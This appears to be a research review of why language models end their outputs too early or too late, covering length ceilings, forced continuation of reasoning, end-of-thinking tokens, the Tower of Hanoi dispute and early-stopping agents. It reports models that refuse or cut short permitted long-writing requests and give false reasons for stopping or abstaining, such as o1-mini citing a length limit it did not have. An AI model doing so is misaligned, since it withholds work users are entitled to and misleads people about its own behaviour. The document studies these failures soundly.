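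To find the cause, Bai and colleagues fine-tuned the base version of GLM-4-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model, on three versions of the same 180,000 examples, removing all answers above a different length from each.

| Longest answer kept | Share of examples kept | Longest output after training |
|---|---|---|
| 500 words | 72% | about 600 words |
| 1,000 words | 98% | about 900 words |
| 2,000 words | 99.9% | about 1,800 words |

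The last two training sets were almost the same size, so the amount of data can't explain why the longest output doubled. The difference was about 3,400 answers of 1,000 to 2,000 words. Only about 2% of the original answers ran past 1,000 words and 0.1% past 2,000. This suggests the model learned to stop before 2,000 words, because about 95% of the answers that passed 1,000 words ended by then.

### Adding 6,000 long answers

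Developers often fine-tune on answers written by other models, which passes on the same length limit. To get longer examples, Bai and colleagues had GPT-4o plan each text and then write it one paragraph at a time, with everything written so far in the prompt. The texts reached about 20,000 words. GPT-4o could therefore continue a text coherently after thousands of words, as long as it only had to write a short piece in each call.

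After training on 6,000 of these texts, each between 2,000 and 32,000 words long, along with the 180,000 ordinary examples, GLM-4-9B and Llama-3.1-8B could write 10,000 to 20,000 words. Fewer than 100 of the added texts had 20,000 words or more, so the new length limit was again near the point where examples became scarce.

Long examples alone were not enough. In another run, Bai and colleagues instead used 6,000 long web texts from pretraining data and had a model invent a request for each. On requests for more than 4,000 words, the model trained on these texts scored 0 out of 100 for length, the same as a model with no added examples. The model trained on GPT-4o's texts scored 80.3. Bai and colleagues blame the poor quality of the web texts and the unnatural requests. A model evidently also has to learn which requests call for a long answer.

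They conclude that the models already had the potential to write at length. The retraining is only moderate evidence for this, because the models trained on the 6,000 texts four times and may have learned something new from GPT-4o about writing long texts.

### Requested and delivered length

*LIFEBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested 26 models on requests for 16 to 8,192 words, and some of those models on longer requests. The table shows roughly how much six of the models wrote when asked for at least a given number of words. The averages are calculated from the published shortfalls, which treat any answer over the minimum as exactly long enough. Chinese text is counted in characters.

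| Model | 2,048 requested | 4,096 | 8,192 | 16,384 | 32,768 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1,400 | 1,400 | 1,400 | 1,100 | not reported |
| GLM-4-9B-Chat | 1,100 | 1,200 | 1,300 | 1,500 | 1,300 |
| LongWriter-GLM4-9B | 1,900 | 3,800 | 6,300 | 8,000 | 8,500 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1,900 | 3,600 | 6,000 | not reported | not reported |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2,000 | 4,000 | 7,000 | 11,500 | 12,100 |
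| o3-mini | 2,000 | 4,000 | 7,200 | 4,600 | 1,000 |

GPT-4o and GLM-4-9B-Chat wrote about the same amount whatever length was requested, which is consistent with a learned ceiling. The LongWriter version of GLM-4-9B wrote much longer answers. But Zhang and colleagues found that this kind of training also has a drawback. When they asked for exactly 1,024 words, the LongWriter version of Llama-3.1-8B missed the target by 143% on average, compared with 48% for the ordinary chat version. An answer can't be more than 100% too short, so many of its answers must have been far too long.

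The drop in o3-mini's figures has a different cause. Zhang and colleagues searched the answers for apologies and claims of inability, and found that o1-mini and o3-mini refused or gave only a partial answer in nearly half of cases when asked for exactly 8,192 words. On average, o3-mini missed that exact target by 66%, but fell only 12% short when asked for *at least* 8,192 words. It could therefore write answers of about this length, but whether it did depended on the wording of the request.

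The models also fell short of their advertised limits. Zhang and colleagues asked each model for at least 32,768 words, or about as many as its token limit allowed if that was lower. Only seven models, all from the Claude and Qwen families, consistently met the target even in the longest tenth of their answers. Among the models that failed, the token limit held back only Gemini 2.0 Flash and some Qwen models. The rest ended their answers well before reaching it.

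### Other reasons for missing a word count

Even without a fixed ceiling on length, a model may also stop early because it overestimates how much it has written. Zhang and colleagues had each model report its word count at the end of its answer. On requests for long answers, most models reported more words than they had written, and GLM-4-9B-Chat repeated the number in the request.

Direct measurements of the stop probability are consistent with models learning when to stop from the answer lengths in their training data. In Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, the stop probability fell as the requested length increased to 2,048 words, but often rose as the requested length increased further.

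Zhang and colleagues doubt that fine-tuning is the root cause. They tested four base models without instruction tuning by putting example exchanges in the prompt. When asked for 8,192 words, the models averaged only 567 to 1,090, and some of their answers were refusals. The researchers suspect that pretraining included too few long texts. But if the example exchanges were short, they could also have kept the answers short. The results don't conflict with the GLM-4-9B experiment, which showed only that fine-tuning can change the maximum length of a model's answers.

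Detailed outlines brought answers much closer to the requested length without retraining. Zhang and colleagues wrote outlines like a book's table of contents and let four models refine them before writing. When 8,192 words were requested, GPT-4o mini's average deviation from that length fell from 85% to 16%, and DeepSeek-V3's fell from 68% to 9%. The models could therefore write that much, although the outlines supplied part of the structure.

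### Long output in 2026

He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *On Stable Long-Form Generation*, asked models for texts of 100 sections totaling 20,000 words, and repeated each request five times. GPT-4o mini averaged 959 words in seven sections, DeepSeek-R1 1,198 words in about four, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 176 words in two. Some models stopped after a few sections with a polite closing remark. Others jumped from an early section to the last one.

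The researchers suggest that the answers end early because the prompt drops out of an overfull context window. That seems unlikely, because the answers are only about 1,000 words long and the models can read far longer texts.

They then changed only the decoding of Qwen2.5-7B. Their method blocks the stop token and common closing phrases until the last section, and raises the probability of the next section title once the current section is long enough. The average length rose from 445 words to 15,651. A language model acting as judge gave the stories the same score as before, 86.7%. This is good evidence that Qwen2.5-7B could write much more than it normally did. But the method also keeps track of the sections for the model, so blocking the stop token doesn't explain the whole gain.

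These models are one or more generations old, and newer ones write longer texts. *Lost in Stories* (2026) reports average story lengths of 9,050 words for GPT-5 with reasoning, 8,929 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 1,241 for GPT-4o. In *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language* (2026), GPT-5's essays averaged about 313,000 characters and GPT-4o mini's about 28,000, but the models wrote them in parts.

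At a few thousand words, some current models are more likely to write too much than too little. *MA-Bench* (2026) tests planning with written briefs of up to 3,000 words. GPT-6 Astra stayed under the cap in all 50 of its briefs, which were about 2,300 words long. Claude Opus 5 reached the cap in 27 of 30. No one appears to have published a test like *LIFEBench* on these models, so it is unclear how long their answers can get.

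### Longer captions with more invented details

The image-captioning models that Mohamed and Kementchedjhieva studied have the same problem on a smaller scale. Their language components can write long texts, but learned to stop early because they were trained on short captions.

To reduce this bias, the researchers fine-tuned each model to make the stop token less probable, until its captions reached 60 tokens. Training changed only the small component that connects the model's image and language parts. It did not use longer captions or reward correct details.

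In BLIP-2 T5, one of the three models, the stop probability fell during training, rose again and then fell a second time. Most of the growth in length came with the second fall. The researchers have no simple explanation for this pattern.

The table shows the results before and after training. The first two measures come from a set of 7,805 images with detailed descriptions, and the last from COCO, a set with short captions.

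| Model | Average words | Share of reference words included | Share of named objects not in the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 OPT | 12 → 34 | 17.1% → 29.6% | 2.5% → 6.2% |
| BLIP-2 T5 | 10 → 39 | 15.6% → 26.3% | 2.4% → 7.3% |
| PaliGemma | 10 → 23 | 17.7% → 25.1% | 3.8% → 4.3% |

Much of the added detail was real. A search system using PaliGemma's captions to pick the right picture from 1,000 city scenes was correct on its first choice 58.6% of the time, up from 26.6%. But BLIP-2 T5's captions became almost four times as long while including only 1.7 times as many of the reference words, and its rate of apparently invented objects tripled. The last column overstates invention because a short reference caption leaves out many objects that are in the picture. Invention still rose in all three models on a second measure that also uses an object detector. Invented details and repetition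 increased with further training.

A longer caption therefore doesn't prove that the model could already write a better one. Only the correct additions are evidence of that ability, and even they don't simply continue the old caption. The retrained models often added new details in the middle of the sentence, so training had changed what they wrote as well as where they stopped.

A score for detail can also be misleading. When Mohamed and Kementchedjhieva blocked the stop token in BLIP-2 OPT, its score for matching objects, attributes and relations rose from 38.9 to 46.7 on one test set. But the output was often several short captions strung together, sometimes followed by fragments of web code.

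### Telling the causes of a short answer apart

An answer may be short because the model learned to stop early, because it learned to favor brevity, or because it reached the provider's length limit. The limit is usually the easiest cause to identify, because the system labels answers that reach it and raising it usually lets them continue. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) recommends that every evaluation report the maximum length, the share of outputs that reached it, the spread of output lengths and the stopping rules.

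The token limit can be hard to notice when a model reasons at length before answering, because the reasoning uses the same budget. In *Same question, different history* (2026), GLM-5.1 gave a complete answer in about 23% of cases with reasoning on and about 95% with it off. A higher limit doesn't always help, though. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) describes five questions on which Claude Opus 4.6 ran out of tokens at a limit of 16,000. At 64,000, it still ran out on some of them, and on others it wrote 50,000 to 60,000 tokens and then refused to answer.

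A content filter can also end an answer, as it did for nine of Claude Fable 5.1's 50 briefs in *MA-Bench*. A model's own explanation for a short answer is poor evidence of a real limit. In Zhang and colleagues' examples, o1-mini wrote that 8,192 words was too much for a single response, although its token limit allowed far more.

If a model has learned to stop early, its answers should level off at about the same length even as the requested length increases. If fine-tuning caused this limit, fine-tuning the same base model on answers of a different length should change it, as it did for GLM-4-9B. Forcing the model to continue, or requesting the text in sections, can then show whether it was able to write more.

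If a model stops early because it prefers brevity, its answers should be well below the longest it can write, and rewording the prompt should lengthen them. *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT-4o wrote about 326 words when asked for 1,000, and 988 when pushed for detail. A ceiling of about 1,400 words can't explain the 326-word answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 176-word answers also seem too short for a ceiling to explain, because the same model did fairly well on requests for 2,000 to 4,000 words in Bai and colleagues' tests.

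These results don't show where the preference came from. GPT-4o missed a target of 1,024 words by only 12% on average in *LIFEBench*, so its brevity may depend on the type of request. One possible source is preference training, in which a model learns from comparisons between better and worse answers. Bai and colleagues showed that this stage can affect length. When they favoured answers that were both good and close to the requested length, the length score on their longest requests rose from 80.3 to 90.3. To find out whether preference training had taught a model to be brief, an experimenter would have to compare versions saved before and after that stage on the same requests.

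A model that follows a stated length limit can appear to prefer short answers. In *MA-Bench*, GPT-5.4's briefs ran to about 2,100 words with a 3,000-word cap and 5,900 without it. The benchmark counted the words before truncating any briefs, so the model was probably following the cap as an instruction.

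## Reasoning models and agents that stop before the task is done

A reasoning model writes out its reasoning before it answers, so it has to stop twice. In many openly available models, a special end-of-thinking token closes the reasoning, and everything after it, up to the ordinary stop token, is the answer. The model gives the end-of-thinking token a probability at each step, as it does any other token. If the model emits it too soon, the answer may look complete even though the reasoning is unfinished.

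### Blocking the end of the reasoning

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) applied forced continuation to this first stop. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 difficult questions with reasoning written by a Google model. Whenever the resulting model, s1-32B, was about to end its reasoning, they blocked the end-of-thinking token and inserted "Wait" instead, and the model continued from there.

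In one example, s1-32B was asked how many r's are in "raspberry". It went through the word letter by letter, skipped one r and arrived at two. After "Wait", it reread the question, counted again and answered three.

On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, the method raised accuracy from 50% to 57%, or from 15 problems to 17. The gains levelled off by the time Muennighoff and colleagues had blocked the token six times per problem. Blocking it too often could send the model into repetitive loops, and the context window limits how long the reasoning can get.

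They also tested whether the added word matters. The table shows accuracy when they blocked the token twice. GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 graduate-level science questions.

| Text added after blocking | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token not blocked | 50.0% | 93.0% | 57.6% |
| None | 50.0% | 90.2% | 55.1% |
| "Alternatively" | 50.0% | 92.2% | 59.6% |
| "Hmm" | 50.0% | 93.0% | 59.6% |
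| "Wait" | 53.3% | 93.0% | 59.6% |

Blocking the token without adding a word never helped, and on MATH-500 it led to 14 fewer correct answers out of 500. With "Wait", s1-32B solved one more AIME problem and four more GPQA questions, but these differences are small enough to be due to chance. Any benefit seems to come from the word, which prompts the model to check its work. In the raspberry example, the reasoning was already complete but wrong, so "Wait" led the model to correct a mistake rather than finish an incomplete argument.

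*Learning a Continue-Thinking Token for Enhanced Test-Time Scaling* (2025) also found only small gains from "Wait", using a smaller reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Forcing one "Wait" raised accuracy from 44.9% to 45.6% on AIME 2024 and from 89.4% to 90.3% on MATH-500. A special token trained to prompt further thinking raised accuracy to 92.6% on MATH-500 and from 88.6% to 94.6% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. Tests that force a single ordinary word can therefore underestimate what further reasoning would achieve, at least on easier problems.

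Reasoning can be short without having stopped too early. When Muennighoff and colleagues sampled repeatedly until the reasoning fit under a set length, accuracy was higher with tighter limits. They suggest that short attempts tend to be on the right track from the start, while long ones contain mistakes and backtracking.

### Reasoning that continues past the answer

Reasoning models also often stop too late. In *TERMINATOR*, Nagle, Saydaliev and colleagues (2026) located the point where a model's reasoning first reached its final answer, correct or not. They trained a small classifier to recognise this point from the model's hidden states. Their method ends the reasoning once most of the classifier's last ten predictions indicate that the model has reached that answer.

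This shortened the reasoning by 14% to 55% on average across four tests of mathematics, programming and science. The hidden states therefore contain information about whether the model has reached the answer, even while it continues to reason. As with other probes, this doesn't show that the information affects whether the model stops.

### When an inserted token fails to end the reasoning

Several methods save computation by inserting the end-of-thinking token themselves to close the reasoning. Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning*, tested two of them on four openly available models. Both methods prompt the model for trial answers as it reasons. One inserts the token when the model is confident enough in an answer, and the other when successive answers agree.

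After the insertion, some models kept reasoning in the space meant for the answer, then emitted a second end-of-thinking token and answered. Averaged over five tests, this happened on 34% of problems for QwQ-32B with the confidence method and 23% with the agreement method. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, the rates were 16% and 28%. For the other two models, they were below 3%. The models never did this when they had ended their reasoning themselves.

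The text before the second token looked like the reasoning that the insertion had cut off. On AIME problems where the 14B DeepSeek model resumed under the confidence method, it wrote a median of 4,674 tokens before the second token, including 22 uses of "Wait". Afterwards it wrote 463 tokens with no "Wait". The model also resumed more often when the insertion had cut off more of its reasoning. On MATH-500, it resumed in about 40% of cases when more than nine-tenths of the reasoning was missing.

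Koh and colleagues suspected that the models paid too little attention to the inserted token. To test this, they added a constant α to the attention score s of that token whenever the model wrote part of its answer:

s′ = s + α.

The network exponentiates these scores to get weights, so α = 4 multiplies the token's weight relative to every other token by e^4, or about 55. With the confidence method, this setting reduced the 14B DeepSeek model's rate of resumed reasoning from 16.3% to 3.8% and nearly halved the length of its answers. Applying the same change to other nearby tokens did not have this effect. This evidence is causal because the researchers changed an internal value directly and observed the resulting behaviour.

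Attention is only part of the explanation. The same kind of change lowered QwQ-32B's rate only from 33.9% to 28.0%. When Koh and colleagues made that model skip the reasoning phase, it still emitted another end-of-thinking token on 60% of problems, which suggests that it learned this behavior in training. In the 14B DeepSeek model, adding a short phrase announcing the answer just before the inserted token cut the rate to 0.1%, so the surrounding text can matter as much as the token.

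The resumed reasoning was often useful. The 14B DeepSeek model got 91.9% of the 99 MATH-500 problems where it resumed right. When the researchers increased its attention to the token, its score on the same problems fell to 79.8%. The insertion had evidently come too soon on some of them, and the model compensated by continuing to reason.

The end-of-thinking token does not reliably mark where reasoning ends, so counting only the tokens before it would miss thousands of tokens of reasoning in some of these outputs. The results from s1-32B also show that blocking the token does not guarantee useful further reasoning.

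### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks of different sizes from one peg to another, using a third peg as needed. Only one disk may move at a time, and a larger disk may never lie on a smaller one. With n disks, the shortest solution takes 2^n − 1 moves.

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested reasoning models on this and three other puzzles of increasing size. The models had to list every move, and a simulator checked the list. The researchers analysed 25 answers from each model at each size.

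Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning switched on, was almost perfect with five disks, which need 31 moves, but began to fail at eight, which need 255. All five reasoning models in the study fell to near-zero accuracy beyond some puzzle size. Their reasoning got longer as the puzzles grew, then got shorter near the size at which accuracy collapsed, even though most of it was well below the output limit. This shortening was strongest in o3-mini and weaker in Claude.

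Shojaee and colleagues also put the solution algorithm in the prompt, so that the models only had to carry it out. Accuracy did not improve, and it still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. They concluded that the models had not learned problem-solving methods that generalise to larger puzzles, and that the shorter reasoning pointed to a fundamental limit.

#### What a sharp fall in accuracy can show

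A sharp fall in accuracy does not require any change in how a model reasons. Suppose a model gets each move right with a probability of 0.99, whatever the size of the puzzle. Its chance of completing the shortest solution is then

0.99^(2^n − 1),

which is 73% for five disks, 28% for seven, 8% for eight and almost zero for ten. Exact match makes a steady small error rate look like a sudden collapse.

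But a constant error rate doesn't fit all of Shojaee and colleagues' results. Claude's first error came after about 100 moves with ten disks, but before move 50 with twelve. If the risk of error were the same at every move, the first error should not come earlier in a larger puzzle. Unless the difference was chance, something about the larger puzzle must have made errors more likely.

#### The reply

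*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) argues that part of the collapse comes from output limits and models' tendency not to list every move. A model that lists the first moves, describes the pattern and stops would score zero, even if it could have continued correctly. This would be premature termination, but under exact-match scoring it would get the same zero as an illegal move.

The length of the list shows how far the output limit could matter. Shojaee and colleagues allowed up to 64,000 tokens. If each move takes about ten tokens, the lists would have these lengths:

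| Disks | Moves | Approximate tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 |

On this estimate, no model could have listed a solution for 13 or more disks. A model that worked through every move in its reasoning and then repeated the list in its answer would have run out of tokens at 12 disks. But the token limit can't explain failures at 8 disks, or an error before move 50, which comes only about 500 tokens into the list.

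Reluctance to write a long list is harder to rule out, but *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a later replication study, describes the original failures beyond about eight disks as broken rules, repeated positions and invalid sequences. These are errors in the moves themselves, so early stopping can't be the whole explanation.

The reply instead asked models to write a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 did this with very high accuracy, using fewer than 5,000 tokens. The reply takes this as evidence that their reasoning was intact and that requiring them to list every move had hidden it.

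That conclusion goes further than the test allows. The reply calls the testing preliminary. The recursive program for Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise, so the models may have remembered it. Writing a program is also a different task from carrying out its steps without a mistake. The experiment with the algorithm in the prompt had already shown that knowing the method was not enough, so a model may be able to state the rule but unable to follow it for 1,023 moves.

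#### Other puzzles

The two sides also disagree about how to measure difficulty. Claude made about 100 correct moves in Tower of Hanoi but only about four in River Crossing, where pairs of people must cross a river with restrictions on who may be left together. The reply points out that Tower of Hanoi needs many moves but little thought for each, while other puzzles require a search. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that large River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so the models may have seen few of them in training. Neither explanation has been tested directly.

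*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* adds that some of the original starting positions had no solution. Giving up on such a puzzle is the right response, but it would score zero. Tower of Hanoi always has a solution, so this objection doesn't apply there. Claude also failed River Crossing with three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves.

#### Why the reasoning got shorter

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* interprets the shorter reasoning as a sign that the models implicitly recognised they could not solve the puzzle. They may instead have decided not to work through every move, or ended their reasoning at a length common in training. The length alone doesn't show which explanation is correct.

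Blocking the end-of-thinking token near the point of collapse would be a more direct test. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) describes a version of this method that adds "Wait" until the reasoning reaches an exact number of tokens. An experimenter could use it to keep the reasoning from shrinking as the number of disks grows. If accuracy recovered, the models had been stopping too soon.

There is some reason to doubt that more reasoning would have helped. Shojaee and colleagues gave Claude and DeepSeek models, with and without reasoning, equal amounts of computation spread over several attempts, and all of them failed on the largest puzzles. They also found that when Claude failed a puzzle, it had often settled on a wrong solution early in its reasoning and used the remaining tokens without correcting it.

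All the models on both sides date from mid-2025 or earlier, so the results don't show at what size current models fail or whether they still shorten their reasoning before failing.

### Agents that end their turn too soon

An agent is a model that works through a task over many turns, using tools such as a code editor and reading the results. The surrounding software typically lets it continue as long as it calls tools, and treats a reply without a tool call as the end of the job. An early stop can therefore leave hours of work unfinished, whereas in a chat it would only shorten one answer.

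Anthropic's warning about empty replies after tool results describes one such case, but it is a developer's observation without a measured rate.

As tool results fill its context window, an agent might also underestimate how much room is left and rush to finish too early. This is plausible because language models are poor at tracking length. When Muennighoff and colleagues specified a limit on reasoning tokens in the prompt, s1-32B stayed within it in only two of five settings. When they limited the number of reasoning steps instead, the model changed the length of each step and used a similar total number of tokens. Zhang and colleagues found that most models overestimated how much they had written in long answers. None of these experiments involved agents.

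An experimenter could test the explanation by giving an agent the same half-finished task twice, with the same amount of space actually left in the context window. The software would report that 10% of the window was left in one run and 80% in the other. If the agent finished the task only when it saw the higher figure, the reported shortage of space made it stop in the other run. If it stopped at the same point in both runs, something else must be the cause, such as the amount of text already in the window.

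### Whether a stated reason is evidence

Models sometimes generate a reason for stopping. An agent may write that it is running out of space, or a chat model may write that the requested text is too long for one reply. The model produces these statements the same way it produces the rest of its text, so they may not describe what made the stop token probable.

#### Saying "stop" and carrying on

In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) collected cases in which a model's words did not match its behaviour. Their prompts were short strings of unrelated characters from many writing systems, chosen to measure how often models produce extremely long outputs. They capped most outputs at about 20,000 tokens.

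In one case, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B wrote that it was confused and needed to stop, then continued for about 18,000 more tokens until it reached the token cap. GPT-OSS-20B repeatedly wrote that it was stuck and went on for another 19,000 tokens. Qwen3.5-9B drafted a sensible request for clarification and labelled it final, but kept revising it until it ran out of tokens.

These models failed by writing too much, not by stopping too early, but the cases show that a model can output a reason to stop while its stop probability stays low. A model might also output a reason for stopping that had nothing to do with why it stopped. The cases don't show how common this mismatch is, because Eshra and colleagues chose them to illustrate different patterns and the strings look nothing like ordinary prompts.

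The same study also found a form of overlong output that can look like early stopping. GPT-5.4 reached the 20,000-token cap on an estimated 1.3% of these prompts. In nearly all such cases, its hidden reasoning had used the entire budget, so a user would see an empty reply.

#### Asking a model why it abstained

In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) gave three commercial models logic questions whose correct answer was always true or false, and asked the models directly for their reasons. When "Unknown" was added as a third option, the models chose it 34.5% of the time on average, and accuracy fell by about 20 percentage points. Adding an unrelated word such as "Cerulean" instead had almost the same effect, because the models treated the extra word as a way to express uncertainty.

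The researchers then repeated the questions on which the models had abstained, without the third option. The models got about 66% right, compared with 50% for guessing. In a separate run, Ling and colleagues asked the models whether they had abstained because they were incapable of answering or because the question was objectively unanswerable. The models chose the second reason in 94.6% to 100% of cases, even though every question had an answer.

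The result is weaker evidence of hidden ability than it may seem. If a model knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses the rest, its expected accuracy is

k + (1 − k)/2.

An accuracy of 66% gives k ≈ 0.32. By this simple estimate, the models could answer, without guessing, only about a third of the questions on which they had abstained. For the rest, "I could not answer" might have been a true explanation, but the models rarely chose it.

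The question about reasons also offered only two choices, and neither mentioned the added option, which the experiment had shown to be a cause. No model could have given that explanation, and an open question might have produced better reasons. The error rate also may not carry over to models that end a long output early, because abstaining from a true-or-false question is a different behavior.

Further evidence suggests that the abstentions did not always reflect the preceding reasoning. Ling and colleagues used a separate classifier to identify the conclusion of each model's written working. For 40.6% of the "Unknown" answers, the classifier judged that the working had reached the correct answer. But the classifier is unreliable. Even on working written without the "Unknown" option, it failed to recover the correct answer about a third of the time.

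A stated reason can still suggest what to test. The token limit alone was enough to check o1-mini's claim that a requested text was too long. If an agent blames a lack of space, the experimenter can change the reported space and see whether the agent continues. Ling and colleagues used the same approach when they removed the third option, which changed the models' answers even though the models' explanations had pointed to the questions.
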